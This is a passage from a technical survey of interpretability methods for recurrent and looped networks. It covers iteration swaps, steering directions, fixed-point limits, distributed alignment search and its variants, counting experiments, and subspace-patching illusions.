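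| Nothing that the network uses | 7 + 1 = 8 | 3 |

In the second row, the network finishes one iteration early. If it then keeps its result, it answers 3, as it does when it ignores the swap, so we need the next total to tell the last two rows apart. The three totals differ whenever the second and third digits are unequal and neither is 0, which is true of 72 percent of random inputs.

The result also depends on how much of the state we copy. The network might keep the total at the answer position and mark each digit as used or unused at the digit's own position. Copying only the answer position would then give 9, copying only the digit positions would give 2 (from 7 + 5), and copying both would give 3.

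Copying the entire state usually can't distinguish one algorithm from another. If h(2) replaces h(1), the next state is F(h(2), e), which is h(3), so the network simply skips one iteration of the original run. The exception is a network that receives a marker for the iteration number, as in one design in *Beyond What Seems Necessary* (2026). If that marker selects the digit, copying the whole state gives 9. A GRU also gives 9 because it receives its digits as external input, but any accurate GRU would pass this test, as with whole-state swaps between inputs.

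### Repeating and skipping a relation

Liang and colleagues swapped hidden states between iterations to find out how their graph-walking models track their progress. In the first of their two designs, the answer position holds the current entity, and the sixth iteration normally applies the sixth relation to it. They kept the entity fixed and changed only the state of one relation.

To make the network repeat the fifth relation, they replaced that relation's state with its state from one iteration earlier, when its turn came. To make the network skip the sixth, they replaced that relation's state with its state from one to four iterations later, when the network had already used it. In the running example, the first swap would correspond to adding the 4 twice (7 + 4, so 1) and the second to skipping the 1 (7 + 5, so 2).

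| | Sixth iteration | Fourteenth iteration |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the previous relation | 58 of 58 | 54 of 59 |
| Skipped the scheduled relation | 58 of 58 | 54 of 58 |
| Correct hop without a swap | 64 of 64 | 60 of 64 |

The last column is beyond the trained range of 11 relations. The first two rows exclude walks where the predicted entity is also the normal one. On the remaining walks, the unaltered network never produced the predicted entity. The swaps worked about as reliably as ordinary hops.

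The skip counts were the same for all four source iterations, which suggests that a relation's state marks that relation as used. By the tenth iteration of an ordinary run, the network has moved on to the tenth relation. But copying the sixth relation's state from that iteration back into the sixth iteration moved the network only to the seventh relation. If the state contained a count of all completed hops, the network should have jumped further ahead.

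Other interventions support this account. When Liang and colleagues froze the states of all relations at the thirteenth iteration, attention from the answer position stayed on the thirteenth relation for the rest of the run. Swapping the answer position's state or its attention queries between iterations had no such effect. Over 32 of these swaps, the attention head that tracks the walk moved to the source iteration's relation in only 0.9 percent of cases. The walk's progress also depends on neighbouring relations. Blocking attention from each relation after the eleventh to the one before it reduced accuracy on the later intermediate entities from 84.0 to 0.6 percent.

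Liang and colleagues also tried the opposite swap, changing the stored value and leaving the inputs alone, in two other models of the same design. One repeatedly multiplied and added modulo 11, and the other composed functions. Replacing the answer position's state with the one from the previous or next iteration lowered accuracy on the correct current value from 98.4 to 6.2 percent in the first model and from 100 percent to zero in the second. Attention stayed on the scheduled input, so the value and the record of progress appear to be at least partly separate. But they scored only the original value and did not check whether the network applied the scheduled operation to the copied value, which would be the 9 in the running example. Accuracy could therefore also have dropped because the network can't process the copied state at that iteration.

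### A direction that marks relations as used

If every relation's state changes in a similar way after use, a single vector might be enough to reverse the change. Liang and colleagues call a relation's state live at the iteration that normally applies the relation, and consumed two iterations later. For walk i and relation k, the difference is

d(i, k) = live(i, k) − consumed(i, k).

They averaged these differences over 64 walks and the fifth to eleventh relations, then rescaled the result:

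v = mean(‖d‖) · mean(d) / ‖mean(d)‖.

The fraction gives the direction of the average difference, and the factor in front scales it to the average length of the individual differences. Suppose the only differences are (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their mean is (3, 0), with length 3, but each has length √10 ≈ 3.16, so v is (3.16, 0). Without the rescaling, v would be too short, because opposing parts of the differences cancel in the mean. They computed a separate v for the input to the block and for the output of each of its three layers, and intervened at all four sites together.

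Replacing the sixth relation's live state with its consumed state lowered next-entity accuracy from 100 to 9.4 percent. Adding v to the consumed state restored accuracy to 100 percent, and subtracting v from the live state had the same effect as replacing it with the consumed state. The remaining 9.4 percent, or 6 of 64 walks, were probably correct by coincidence. Six walks are also missing from the skip counts because skipping the relation leads to the same entity as applying it.

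Adding the direction v also restored accuracy at positions that were not used to estimate it. At the fourteenth relation, accuracy returned to its normal level, while the random vector from the negative controls had no effect. At the seventeenth, accuracy was 81.2 percent in the unaltered run, 9.4 percent with the consumed state and 85.9 percent after adding v. These tests used the same walks as the estimate, so they show that the direction transfers to new positions but not whether it transfers to new walks.

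Two further models, each with its own v, gave similar results:

| State of the scheduled input | Second graph model | Multiplication modulo 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Live (unaltered run) | 93.8% | 92.2% |
| Consumed | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| Consumed plus v | 93.8% | 90.6% |
| Live minus v | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| Consumed plus random vector | 7.8% | 17.2% |

In the function-composition model, the direction moved attention in the same way, but the value being read stayed correct throughout. This result is therefore evidence about where the network attends, but not about the step that follows.

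The mark also weakens along the walk. Measured along the direction from the early relations, the gap between live and consumed states stays near 28 up to the fifteenth relation, then falls to 16.1 at the twenty-first and 9.1 at the twenty-third. Final accuracy also falls as the number of relations grows, from 70.3 percent with 19 to 1.6 percent with 29. The weakening mark may contribute, although the restoration experiment described earlier shows that the state at the answer position also deteriorates.

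### Readable values that the network can't use

In the second design, each entity appears at the position of the relation that leads to it. A copy of an entity's state saved five iterations late hardly works at a new position. Liang and colleagues call this late copy "aged" and the original copy "fresh". They estimated a second direction with the formula above, using fresh minus aged states.

The table shows the average probability of the predicted next entity after the second entity of a walk was copied to the fifth position. The last column shows how often the logit lens could still decode the copied entity from its aged state.

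| Model | Fresh | Aged | Aged plus v | Fresh minus v | Aged entity readable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.650 | 0.038 | 0.698 | 0.031 | 96.9% |
| Second | 0.612 | 0.050 | 0.935 | 0.032 | 100% |
| Third | 0.434 | 0.008 | 0.553 | 0.008 | 65.6% |

In the first two models, the output layer can still decode the entity from the aged state, but the network can barely apply the next relation to it. Adding the direction makes the entity usable again. In the second model, the resulting score of 0.935 is far above that of an ordinary fresh state, so the direction may strengthen the effect beyond its normal level instead of just undoing the ageing. Liang and colleagues also note that fresh and aged states differ in other ways, including their length, so the experiment doesn't isolate a single feature that makes the entity usable.

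The same vector also raised the aged state's score at later positions in longer walks, from 0.016 to 0.555 at position 12 but only from 0.029 to 0.115 at position 16.

Some processing of the relation must also have already happened at the position that receives the entity. When Liang and colleagues reset the next position to its state from before the first iteration, the score of a fresh copy fell from 0.650 to 0.057. The reset state identified the correct relation almost perfectly, so the drop came from losing that earlier processing.

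A correct value can even do harm if it is inserted too early. In walks of 29 hops, replacing the state at position 13 at the start of an iteration with the state at the same position from the end of that iteration lowered the highest average probability of the correct next entity during the rest of the run from 0.777 to 0.040. If only the entity mattered, giving the network the right one an iteration early should have done no harm.

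Zhou and colleagues found that a state may need more iterations after its answer becomes readable. Their models process one input symbol per iteration, so the answer at position k first appears at iteration k. They froze each position's state at that iteration and let the other positions continue. This requires no second input, since each frozen state is the position's own earlier state. They used two kinds of model that keep nearly all final answers correct for another 32 iterations after training would have stopped. Freezing lowered accuracy at the last position from 100 to 4.1 percent in one kind and 6.3 percent in the other. Freezing each position four iterations later did no harm.

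They obtained the same pattern with a released recurrent network that solves mazes. It solved none of 32 mazes when they froze each pixel as soon as its answer appeared, and all 32 when they waited four more iterations before freezing. In these networks, later positions still depend on updates to a position after its own answer is readable. In the graph models, by contrast, the useful period comes early and ends while the entity is still readable.

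Either pattern can make a swap between iterations fail even though the network reuses the same operation. If we copy the 8 into an earlier iteration and get something other than 9, 3 or 8, the copied state may have been too new or too old, so we should save the source state at several iterations before concluding that the network performs a different operation each time.

### Steering a frozen loop

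Since the weights are the same at every iteration, differences in what the block does must come from the state, the input or an iteration marker. Wu and colleagues tested how far the state alone can change the step. Their graph-walking models have no re-injection. They froze a model that had learned to answer eight-hop questions in six iterations, then added a seventh:

h(7) = F(J(h(6))), with J(h) = h(D + AB) + b.

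Here D is a diagonal matrix, A and B are thin matrices whose product has rank at most 48, and b is a vector. In total, J has 25,088 adjustable parameters. J acts on each position separately, so only the frozen block can combine information from several positions to look up a link.

One version of J was trained to move the answer one node further and another to move it two, and both nearly always succeeded on new graphs. Without J, the extra iteration moved the answer one node further in 48.2 percent of cases.

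Repeated use was less reliable. The table shows accuracy after two extra iterations, each with its own change:

| First change | Second change | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| One node | One node | 93.6% |
| One node | Two nodes | 65.3% |
| Two nodes | One node | 74.5% |
| Two nodes | Two nodes | 68.1% |

Both middle rows should end three nodes further on, so the order would not matter if each change only selected a step and left a normal state behind. On a fresh set of graphs, accuracy at the third use was 56.3 percent for repeated one-node changes and 23.6 percent for repeated two-node changes. By the eighth use, accuracy for mixed sequences was 10.1 percent. Always repeating the original eight-hop answer would have scored 17.1 percent, because some walks return to it.

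#### Existing steps or new ones

A trained change is weaker evidence about the algorithm than a state from an ordinary run, because training might find an unusual input that makes the block produce the target even if the network never works that way on its own. Wu and colleagues therefore asked whether the possible steps depend on what the model had learned.

They trained five pairs of eight-iteration models. The two models in each pair started with the same weights and saw the same inputs. One received a loss only on the final answer, while the other also received a loss for the correct node after each iteration. They then froze the models and trained J on an extra iteration as before:

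| Training | Without J | One-node change | Two-node change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | Stays at the answer | 66.5% | 50.5% |
| Every iteration | Moves one node | 100% | 13.2% |

The models trained to move one node at a time were easy to steer by one node but hard to steer by two. In every pair, two-node steering worked better in the model trained only on final answers. If J supplied the step itself, the frozen model's training should have mattered less.

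Differences between the six-iteration models suggest the same. In runs 3, 5 and 7, the most common prediction advances two nodes per iteration before it settles. In these runs, two successive two-node changes succeeded in 85 to 98 percent of cases, but two successive one-node changes in only 18 to 23 percent. Run 6, which produced the earlier results, moves at both speeds and was the most accurate of the five at two successive one-node changes. Wu and colleagues tried only one family of linear maps, so these results don't limit what other changes to the state could achieve.

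#### The role of attention

An attention head's output is αV, where the pattern α is a set of weights that determines which positions the head reads from, and the values V are the content at those positions. An experimenter can move the pattern from one run to another without moving the values.

Wu and colleagues used two graphs to check that the pattern selects a link. Suppose the first run is at node C, which leads to D, and the second is at A, which leads to B. The second run's graph also links C to E. Moving the first run's pattern into the second run should make the second run follow its own link from C and answer E. Moving the head's complete output should make it answer D instead. The first prediction was right in 77.8 percent of cases and the second in 80.9 percent.

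They then moved patterns between runs on the same graph, with and without steering:

| Pattern moved | Answer counted | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| From steered to unsteered run | One node further | 39.2% | 61.6% |
| From unsteered to steered run | One node further | 99.7% | 68.1% |
| From two-node to one-node run | Two nodes further | 0.1% | 65.9% |
| From one-node to two-node run | One node further | 0.5% | 78.5% |

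All four rows report replacements of patterns in the block's second layer, only at the answer position in the first two rows and at every position in the last two. Replacing the patterns alone raised accuracy to only 61.6 percent instead of 99.7, so the patterns clearly carry part of the effect, but steering must also work through other parts of the state. The figures are averages over three models that Wu and colleagues chose because their predictions advance by both one and two nodes, so these models may not be typical. A similar test on the language model Ouro, covered later, gave a stronger effect.

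This resembles the relation swaps of Liang and colleagues, where changing one relation's state moved attention to another. In both cases the block's general operation is to follow the selected link, and the state determines which link is selected. The hypothesis for such a network should include a variable for the selected link as well as one for the current node.

### Why settled loops give no information

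Swaps between iterations can reveal a step only while the state is still changing. To see why, write G(h) = F(h, e) for one iteration on a fixed input, with no iteration marker. Suppose the run reaches a fixed point h* at iteration r. Since G(h*) = h*, every later state is also h*. It follows that:

1. Swapping states between two iterations from r onwards replaces h* with h*, so nothing changes. The same is true if we swap only part of the state.
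2. Skipping k of the m remaining iterations gives Gᵐ⁻ᵏ(h*) instead of Gᵐ(h*), and both equal h*.
3. Any measure of similarity between these iterations compares h* with itself, and so does any comparison of how the block responds to small changes around h*.

None of these results depends on the states before iteration r. They would be the same whether the network had added the digits one at a time, added them all at once or reached a wrong answer.

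Zhang and colleagues, who prove this in a similar way, also cover loops that only come close to a fixed point. Suppose one more iteration changes the state by at most ε, and each iteration shrinks the distance between two states to at most L times its previous size, with L below 1. Skipping k iterations then changes the state by at most

ε + Lε + L²ε + … + Lᵏ⁻¹ε < ε / (1 − L),

and any iterations that follow shrink the difference further. With ε = 0.01 and L = 0.5, the limit is 0.02, which will rarely change an answer.

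Their evidence comes from 64 small looped transformers trained on parity or on adding 1 to a binary number, all of which were perfect on inputs of the trained length. They include the 50 models mentioned earlier, in which skipping one iteration never made a correct answer wrong. The block's responses to small changes were also very similar at neighbouring iterations, with similarity scores between 0.85 and 0.99. Neither these scores nor the similarity of states or attention patterns clearly correlated with success on longer inputs (rank correlations were between −0.32 and 0.32).

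Over the last third of the iterations, a single iteration changed the state by less than 1 percent in all 64 models. This fits the fixed-point explanation, although Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that small changes don't prove that the loop shrinks differences. In a later set of 16 models, trained on the 60-element group, similarity between neighbouring states did predict success on longer inputs, with a correlation of −0.77. Some of those runs had failed to learn the task, and similarity mainly separated them from runs that were still computing. Similarity can therefore help detect that a network has stopped working, even if it can't identify which algorithm a network uses.

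A better version of the skip test leaves out one, two or four iterations, starting at each iteration in turn. Zhang and colleagues sort the results by whether the skip begins before or after the network has completed its answers, which they determine from the same readings they use for convergence time. Skips are harmless at any point in models that gradually refine an answer, but only after completion in models that work along the sequence.

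Different positions may settle at different times. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) measures this in the language model Huginn through the relative change at each position,

‖h(t) − h(t−1)‖ / ‖h(t−1)‖,

and counts a position as settled once this stays below 2 percent for the rest of the observed run. Later positions sometimes settled before earlier ones, and the correlation between position and settling time was only 0.14. An average over the whole input can therefore hide a position that is still changing. It can also hide one that has already settled, where a swap between iterations would have almost no effect even while the rest of the network is still at work.

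States that repeat in a cycle cause the same problem. If h(t + 4) = h(t), copying a state from four iterations later changes nothing. The parity model that cycled through four clusters roughly met this condition. The experimenter should measure the distance between the two states before the swap and choose a source iteration whose state clearly differs from the one it will replace.

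## Learning which part of the state to swap

Most of the swaps so far replaced the whole state at an iteration or the whole vector at a position. Such a vector usually contains several variables, and copying it moves all of them together. A counting task in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (Grant, Goodman and McClelland, 2025) illustrates this problem. A network reads a row of items and then a trigger symbol, after which it must give one response per item and stop. Throughout the task, it must keep track of how many responses remain to be given (the count) and whether it is reading or responding (the phase).

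Suppose the base run has read one item and the trigger and has given its one response, so it should now stop. The source run has read three items but not the trigger. The prediction depends on what we copy:

| Copied from the source run | Count | Phase | What should follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | Responding | The network stops |
| Count | 3 | Responding | Three responses, then a stop |
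| Phase | 0 | Reading | After one more item and the trigger, one response |
| Whole state | 3 | Reading | After one more item and the trigger, four responses |

Any accurate GRU passes the last row, as with the earlier whole-state swaps. The two rows above it test the algorithm, but to use them we need to know which part of the state holds the count. Picking neurons by eye is unreliable because networks spread a variable over many neurons and use the same neuron for several variables. In a small LSTM, Grant and colleagues found two neurons whose activity closely followed the count, but swapping both gave an IIA of only 39.9 percent.

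### Distributed alignment search

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), a method that learns which part of the state to swap. DAS multiplies the state h, a vector of n numbers, by an orthogonal matrix Q to get z = Qh. Each of the n numbers in z measures h along one of n perpendicular directions. This is like turning the axes of a graph without stretching them. The hypothesis is that the first k coordinates of z hold the variable.

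Let D be a diagonal matrix with ones in the first k places and zeros elsewhere, and let I be the identity matrix. The swapped state is

h* = Q⁻¹[(I − D) Q h(base) + D Q h(source)].

We rotate both states, take k coordinates from the source and the rest from the base, and rotate the result back. Because the directions are perpendicular, the swap changes the base state only along the k chosen directions.

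The search then goes as follows:

1. Choose a place in the network and a value of k, and start from some orthogonal Q.
2. Draw a pair of inputs and use the algorithm to work out the counterfactual prediction y*.
3. Make the swap with the current Q, let the network finish, and compute the loss −log P(y*), where P is the network's output probability.
4. Adjust Q by gradient descent to reduce the average loss, keeping it orthogonal and leaving the network's own weights fixed.
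5. Repeat for other places and values of k, choose among them on validation pairs, and report IIA on pairs that played no part in training or selection.

Interchange intervention training uses the same kind of loss, but there the alignment stays fixed and the network changes.

### An example with two numbers

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the rotation with a network that answers yes only if two inputs, a and b, are both true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, it computes

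u = 0.94a − 0.34b and v = 0.34a + 0.94b,

and answers yes if u + v is greater than 1.8. It gets all four inputs right. Since 0.94 and 0.34 are the cosine and sine of 20 degrees, the state (u, v) is just the point (a, b) turned by 20 degrees.

Suppose the base run has a = 0, b = 1 and state (−0.34, 0.94), and the source run has a = b = 1 and state (0.60, 1.28). Replacing the base run's a with the source run's should make the network answer yes. If we assume that u stands for a and copy u, the state becomes (0.60, 0.94). The sum is 1.54, and the network answers no.

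Now let Q rotate both states back by 20 degrees, which gives (0, 1) and (1, 1). Copying the first coordinate of the second state into the first state gives (1, 1), and undoing the rotation gives (0.60, 1.28). The coordinates sum to 1.88, and the network outputs yes.

Over all 16 ordered pairs and both variables, 30 of 32 swaps succeed without the rotation, and all 32 succeed with it. The network represents a and b separately, so the two failures come from our choice of axes. Any rotation between about 14 and 23 degrees gets all 32 swaps right, so even a perfect IIA determines the directions only approximately.

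### Hierarchical equality

The first full test of DAS used the task of the two circuits described earlier: given two pairs of objects, answer yes if both pairs match or neither does. Geiger and colleagues represented the objects as random vectors and trained a feed-forward network with three hidden layers, which was also perfect on objects it had never seen. They then compared three algorithms that all solve the task. These are the best scores in the first hidden layer, where 50 percent is chance:

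| Variables in the algorithm | DAS | Best block of neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair matches | 100% | 60% |
| Whether the left pair matches | 99% | 64% |
| Which object comes first | 52% | 50% |

Without the rotation, we would have rejected the right algorithm. The DAS scores are slightly inflated because they are the best of three searches and come from the training pairs, but the 40-point gap is too large for that to matter much. In the third layer, the score for the first algorithm fell to about 50 percent, presumably because the network had already combined the two comparisons.

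A subspace that passes the test may still contain something more basic than the proposed variable. To check this, they froze the first rotation and trained another inside the subspace for the left pair to find the identity of the first object. The second rotation scored 51 percent, so the subspace seems to hold the comparison and not the objects. In the language model BERT, however, a subspace that appeared to record whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal", split almost perfectly (up to 98 percent) into parts that identified the words.

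The same check would be useful for the running total. A subspace that seems to hold 7 might instead hold the digits 3 and 4 separately, with the network adding them later. Copying the subspace would produce the right answer in both cases, but a second search for the 4 could distinguish them.

### Finding the size and the place

DAS leaves the experimenter to choose k and the place, and trying every combination is expensive. For a state of 1,024 numbers, a full search over k alone would take 1,024 trainings. Wu and colleagues developed Boundless DAS for their study of Alpaca, the price-checking language model discussed earlier. It replaces the ones and zeros in D with a soft mask. For coordinate i, the mask value is

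m(i) = σ((i − b₁)/β) · σ((b₂ − i)/β),

where σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Training learns the borders b₁ and b₂ along with the rotation and gradually shrinks β, which sharpens the borders. For the final evaluation, the mask values become exactly 0 or 1.

In Alpaca, each successfully aligned variable needed only 5 to 10 percent of the space, or roughly 200 to 400 of 4,096 directions. A rotation learned for prices between 5.49 and 8.49 dollars had an IIA of 94 percent on that range and 95 percent on prices between 2.51 and 5.51 dollars. This is stronger evidence than a high score on new pairs from the original range, because the rotation was not fitted to the new prices.

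Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *HyperDAS*, automated the choice of position. A second network reads a description of the variable, such as "the country of a city", together with the hidden states of both runs. It picks the positions to swap and produces a vector v, which reflects a fixed subspace R′ into a new one:

R = R′(I − 2vvᵀ / vᵀv).

On the language model Llama3-8B, the method set a new best score on RAVEL, a benchmark that checks whether a swap changes one attribute of an entity and leaves the others alone. The method could save a lot of searching in a looped transformer whose total moves from position to position. However, v depends on the two runs, so the subspace can differ from pair to pair, and success would be weaker evidence that the network stores its total in one fixed place. Sun and colleagues worry that such a powerful search could insert information into the network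 instead of finding it there.

The PLOT method of Chang and colleagues avoids learning rotations during the search. It records how a swap at each candidate place changes the network's outputs, and how a swap of each variable changes the algorithm's. It then matches the two collections by optimal transport, a technique for pairing up two sets at the lowest total cost. The matches can define a swap directly, or they can tell DAS where to look:

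| Task | PLOT alone | PLOT, then DAS | DAS at every place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical equality | 99.3%, 4 seconds | not tested | 99.7%, 184 seconds |
| Binary addition in a GRU | 93.6%, 20 seconds | 99.1%, 15 seconds | 99.1%, 55 seconds |
| Multiple choice in Gemma-2-2B | 86.1%, 68 minutes | 87.5%, 25 minutes | 89.6%, 510 minutes |

For the GRU and the language model, the column for PLOT alone reports its best version, which first picks a time step or layer and then searches within it along the principal components, the directions in which the states vary most. In the GRU, a full search fits DAS for three carried digits at four time steps with five values of k, for a total of 60 rotations. PLOT first picks one time step per carry, which reduces the total to 15 without losing accuracy. Either search takes under a minute for a GRU this small, so the smaller search matters more with larger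 models or many iterations.

The multiple-choice task comes from *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that compares methods for locating variables in language models. DAS did best. Features from sparse autoencoders, which are trained without labels to re-express a state as a small number of active features, were no better than plain neurons. On the multiple-choice task, Chang and colleagues similarly got 72 percent by selecting among neurons and 76 percent by selecting among autoencoder features, but selecting among principal components gave 86 percent in 15 minutes. Principal components are therefore a quick first attempt before a full DAS search. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that later entries using non-linear maps improved substantially on the benchmark's results, although such maps also make a high score easier to reach.

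### Number variables in GRUs and LSTMs

The counting study by Grant and colleagues applies DAS to recurrent networks from start to finish. They trained GRUs and LSTMs on three versions of the task. In the first, the items come in three kinds; in the second, all items look alike; and in the third, items and responses use the same symbol, so only the trigger separates them. Each sequence had 1 to 20 items, and training left out sequences with 4, 9, 14 and 17 items to test generalization. No label stated a number. They did five training runs for each version, and all the networks they analysed were more than 99 percent accurate.

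They compared two main algorithms for the recurrent networks:

- Up-Down keeps one count, which rises with each item and falls with each response, and stops when it reaches zero.
- Up-Up counts items and responses separately and stops when the counts are equal.

Up-Down and Up-Up both also track the phase, but their predictions differ. Suppose the base run has read three items and given one response, while the source run has read two items and given two responses. Copying the Up-Down count of 0 from the source run into the base run should make the network stop at once, whereas copying the Up-Up item count of 2 should make it give one more response.

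For each swap, they picked a time step in the base run and, independently, one in the source run, so a state from a run that had read two items could go into a run that had already given twelve responses. A single Q had to work for every combination. They swapped either 16 coordinates or half the state, whichever worked better, and for the LSTMs they joined the hidden state and the cell state into one vector. Each search used 10,000 training pairs, with separate pairs for validation and testing. A swap counted as a success only if the network got every remaining response and the stop right.

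| Network and task | Up-Down: count | Up-Down: phase | Up-Up: items | Up-Up: responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU, three kinds of item | 94.6% | 93.7% | 48.1% | 41.7% |
| GRU, one kind of item | 90.8% | 88.9% | 60.6% | 47.7% |
| GRU, same symbol for both | 37.0% | 37.3% | 25.0% | 40.2% |
| LSTM, three kinds of item | 99.3% | 99.1% | 54.2% | 53.7% |
| LSTM, one kind of item | 98.9% | 99.1% | 40.9% | 43.9% |
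| LSTM, same symbol for both | 95.8% | 95.0% | 86.0% | 80.1% |

When items and responses have different symbols, the networks clearly favour Up-Down. The phase scores should be compared with a higher baseline than the others. About half of the random pairs are already in the same phase, so a swap with no effect would score about 50 percent. The same-symbol GRU scored 37 percent, which suggests that the swap damaged the state.

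That GRU fits neither algorithm, even though it solves the task. The way its state moves may explain why. In the GRU with three kinds of item, the state moves along a line while reading, jumps sideways at the trigger and returns along a parallel line. In the same-symbol GRU, the state jumps back to the start of the parallel line and moves in the same direction as before, at a speed that depends on the number of items. Grant and colleagues wrote a new algorithm to match this movement, with a fixed endpoint and a variable step size, but its IIA was only 58.1 percent.

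Grant and colleagues then replaced Q with an invertible linear map whose directions need not be perpendicular. In the same-symbol GRU, this raised the score for the Up-Down count to 99.1 percent, but it also raised the scores for both Up-Up counts to at least 97 percent. The Up-Down count is the difference between the two Up-Up counts, so a linear map can convert one description into the other. They therefore conclude only that an experimenter can recover a count and a phase from this GRU and use them to control its behaviour, not that the GRU has a separate count and phase.

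Even in the networks that fit Up-Down well, the count isn't fully discrete. Swaps failed more often when the counts were large or far apart, possibly because small numbers are more common in training, since every sequence of 20 items also passes through all the smaller counts. The DAS training pairs have the same imbalance, so part of the effect may come from the DAS search. GRUs with larger states generally scored higher. During training, IIA rose together with accuracy and levelled off at about the same time, which suggests the networks did not first learn separate solutions for different numbers and merge them later.

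#### The same task in a transformer

Ordinary two-layer transformers solved the task without a running count. DAS reached an IIA of only 11 to 13 percent for the Up-Down count. In a more direct test, Grant and colleagues replaced the entire vector at the latest position after the first layer with one from another sequence. The transformers trained on three kinds of item kept their original behaviour in 96.4 percent of cases, whereas a GRU would have followed the other sequence.

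The transformers seem to go back to the input at each step, assign +1 to every item and −1 to every response, and add up the values. Swapping the value of a single input gave an IIA of 80.0 percent. This rose to 93.5 percent in transformers trained with blank symbols among the items, so that they couldn't use position as a substitute for counting.

The two-layer transformers were too shallow to keep a running count. Only attention moves information between positions, and each attention layer can pass the count on by just one step, so two layers allow only two updates, far too few for 20 items. A looped transformer applies attention again in every iteration, so it could keep a running total given enough iterations. But it can also recompute the total from the input, particularly with re-injection, so we can't infer from the GRU results which method it will learn.

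### One rotation for the whole loop or one per iteration

No published study seems to have fitted DAS across the iterations of a looped transformer. The closest work is probably by Sesodia and colleagues, who used probes and swapped whole vectors. But the counting study and PLOT suggest how such an experiment could work.

The state passed between iterations is the natural place to apply the rotation. In the model from *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model* (2026), for example, there is no attention to earlier iterations, so one iteration can influence the next only through this state. The experimenter can fit one Q for all iterations, as Grant and colleagues did for time steps, or a separate Q(t) for each, as Chang and colleagues did.

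A shared rotation tests the stronger claim that the network keeps the total in the same directions throughout. Suppose instead that it stores the total along a single direction, which turns by 30 degrees at every iteration. If two runs differ only in their total, a swap along the direction from the first iteration transfers

cos²(angle)

of the difference. That is 75 percent at the second iteration, 25 percent at the third and nothing at the fourth. Separate rotations would transfer all of it every time. The network could still be doing one addition per iteration, so a failed shared rotation doesn't rule out the algorithm.

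Separate rotations are also more flexible. Choosing 16 directions in a 128-dimensional state takes about 2,000 parameters, so a separate choice for each of eight iterations takes about 16,000. If the total number of training pairs stays the same, each rotation is fitted to only an eighth of them. Separate rotations will therefore tend to look better on the training pairs, and a fair comparison requires held-out pairs.

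Different iterations can use the same subspace but encode values differently in it. For example, the pattern for 7 after the first iteration might mean 2 after the second. Only swaps between iterations would reveal this, as with whole states, so the experimenter should draw the two iterations independently, as in the counting study.

If only separate rotations work, the experimenter can still test swaps between iterations by adapting a method for comparing networks. Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, learns one rotation per network so that part of one network's state can replace the matching part of another's. Treating iterations t and u as the two networks gives

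h*(t) = Q(t)⁻¹[(I − D) Q(t) h(base, t) + D Q(u) h(source, u)].

Success would mean that the total has a different code at each iteration but that a rotation can translate between them.

#### Fitting early and testing late

A shared rotation trained on every iteration may be a compromise that fits them all moderately well. A harder test is to train it on early iterations and apply it unchanged to later ones. For a network that does eight additions in eight iterations, we could train the rotation Q on iterations 1 to 4 and test it on 5 to 7. We would have to exclude iteration 8 because the running total is then also the answer, so copying the answer would look like a success.

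The result is easier to interpret next to a second rotation fitted on the late iterations:

| Early rotation, late iterations | Late rotation, late iterations | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High IIA | High IIA | The network uses the same directions throughout |
| Low IIA | High IIA | The directions or the code have changed |
| Low IIA | Low IIA | The schedule is wrong, the state has deteriorated, or no linear subspace holds the total |
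| High IIA | Low IIA | The late search failed, perhaps for lack of pairs |

The training and test sets should contain different inputs as well as different iterations. States of the same input at neighbouring iterations can be very similar, so a rotation could otherwise succeed on late states because it was trained on nearly identical earlier ones. More additions follow an early swap than a late one, so there are more chances for a later error to spoil the answer. Checking the next total as well as the final answer makes early and late swaps easier to compare. The late iterations must also come before the network settles.

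## When a subspace swap gives a misleading result

A subspace found by distributed alignment search can pass tests on held-out pairs even if the network never uses it in ordinary runs. The training loss is low for any swap that produces the predicted answer, even one that works through a pathway the network doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains how this happens and calls it an interpretability illusion.

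### A swap that takes another route

Their example is a network that copies a number x to its output through three hidden numbers:

h = (x, 0, x) and y = h3 + 2 · h2.

Since h2 is always 0 in ordinary runs, the output is h3. h1 also equals x, so it varies with the input, but it has no effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues therefore call h1 disconnected. They call h2 dormant because it could affect the output but never varies in ordinary runs.

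Suppose x is −1 in the base run and 1 in the source run, so the states are (−1, 0, −1) and (1, 0, 1). Swapping h3 gives the output 1, as it should. Swapping only h1 or only h2 leaves the output at −1. Now take the direction halfway between h1 and h2, v = (1, 1, 0)/√2. A swap along a single direction of length one is

h* = h(base) + (v · h(source) − v · h(base)) v.

The two products are 1/√2 and −1/√2, so the swap adds √2 · v, or (1, 1, 0), to the base state. The result is (0, 1, −1), and the output is −1 + 2 · 1 = 1.

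The same thing happens for every pair of inputs, so this direction has an IIA of 100 percent. Yet h3, which normally carries the signal, still holds the base run's −1. The swap wrote half of the difference in h1 between the runs into h2, and it reached the output from there. If we instead replace h1 and h2 each with its own source value, the state becomes (1, 0, −1) and the output stays at −1.

If v makes an angle α with the disconnected direction, the swap changes the activation along the dormant direction by cos α · sin α times the difference. This fraction is largest at 45 degrees, where it is one half, so a search for the strongest effect will tend towards an even mix of the two directions.

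### Evidence from GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, a language model with 12 layers. Given a sentence such as "Anna and Ben went to the park, and Ben gave a ball to", the model usually continues with "Anna". Wang and colleagues had earlier found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in layers 9 to 11 use this signal to copy the other name. The signal travels through the residual stream, a vector of 768 numbers to which every layer adds its output.

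The MLP of layer 8 lies between the two groups of heads. It is a small feed-forward network that expands the vector to 3,072 numbers and shrinks it again. Wang and colleagues had found no significant role for it in this task. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to fit one direction inside this MLP and another in the residual stream just after it. They tested both directions on pairs of sentences that differed only in the order of the names, using new names, objects, places and sentence patterns.

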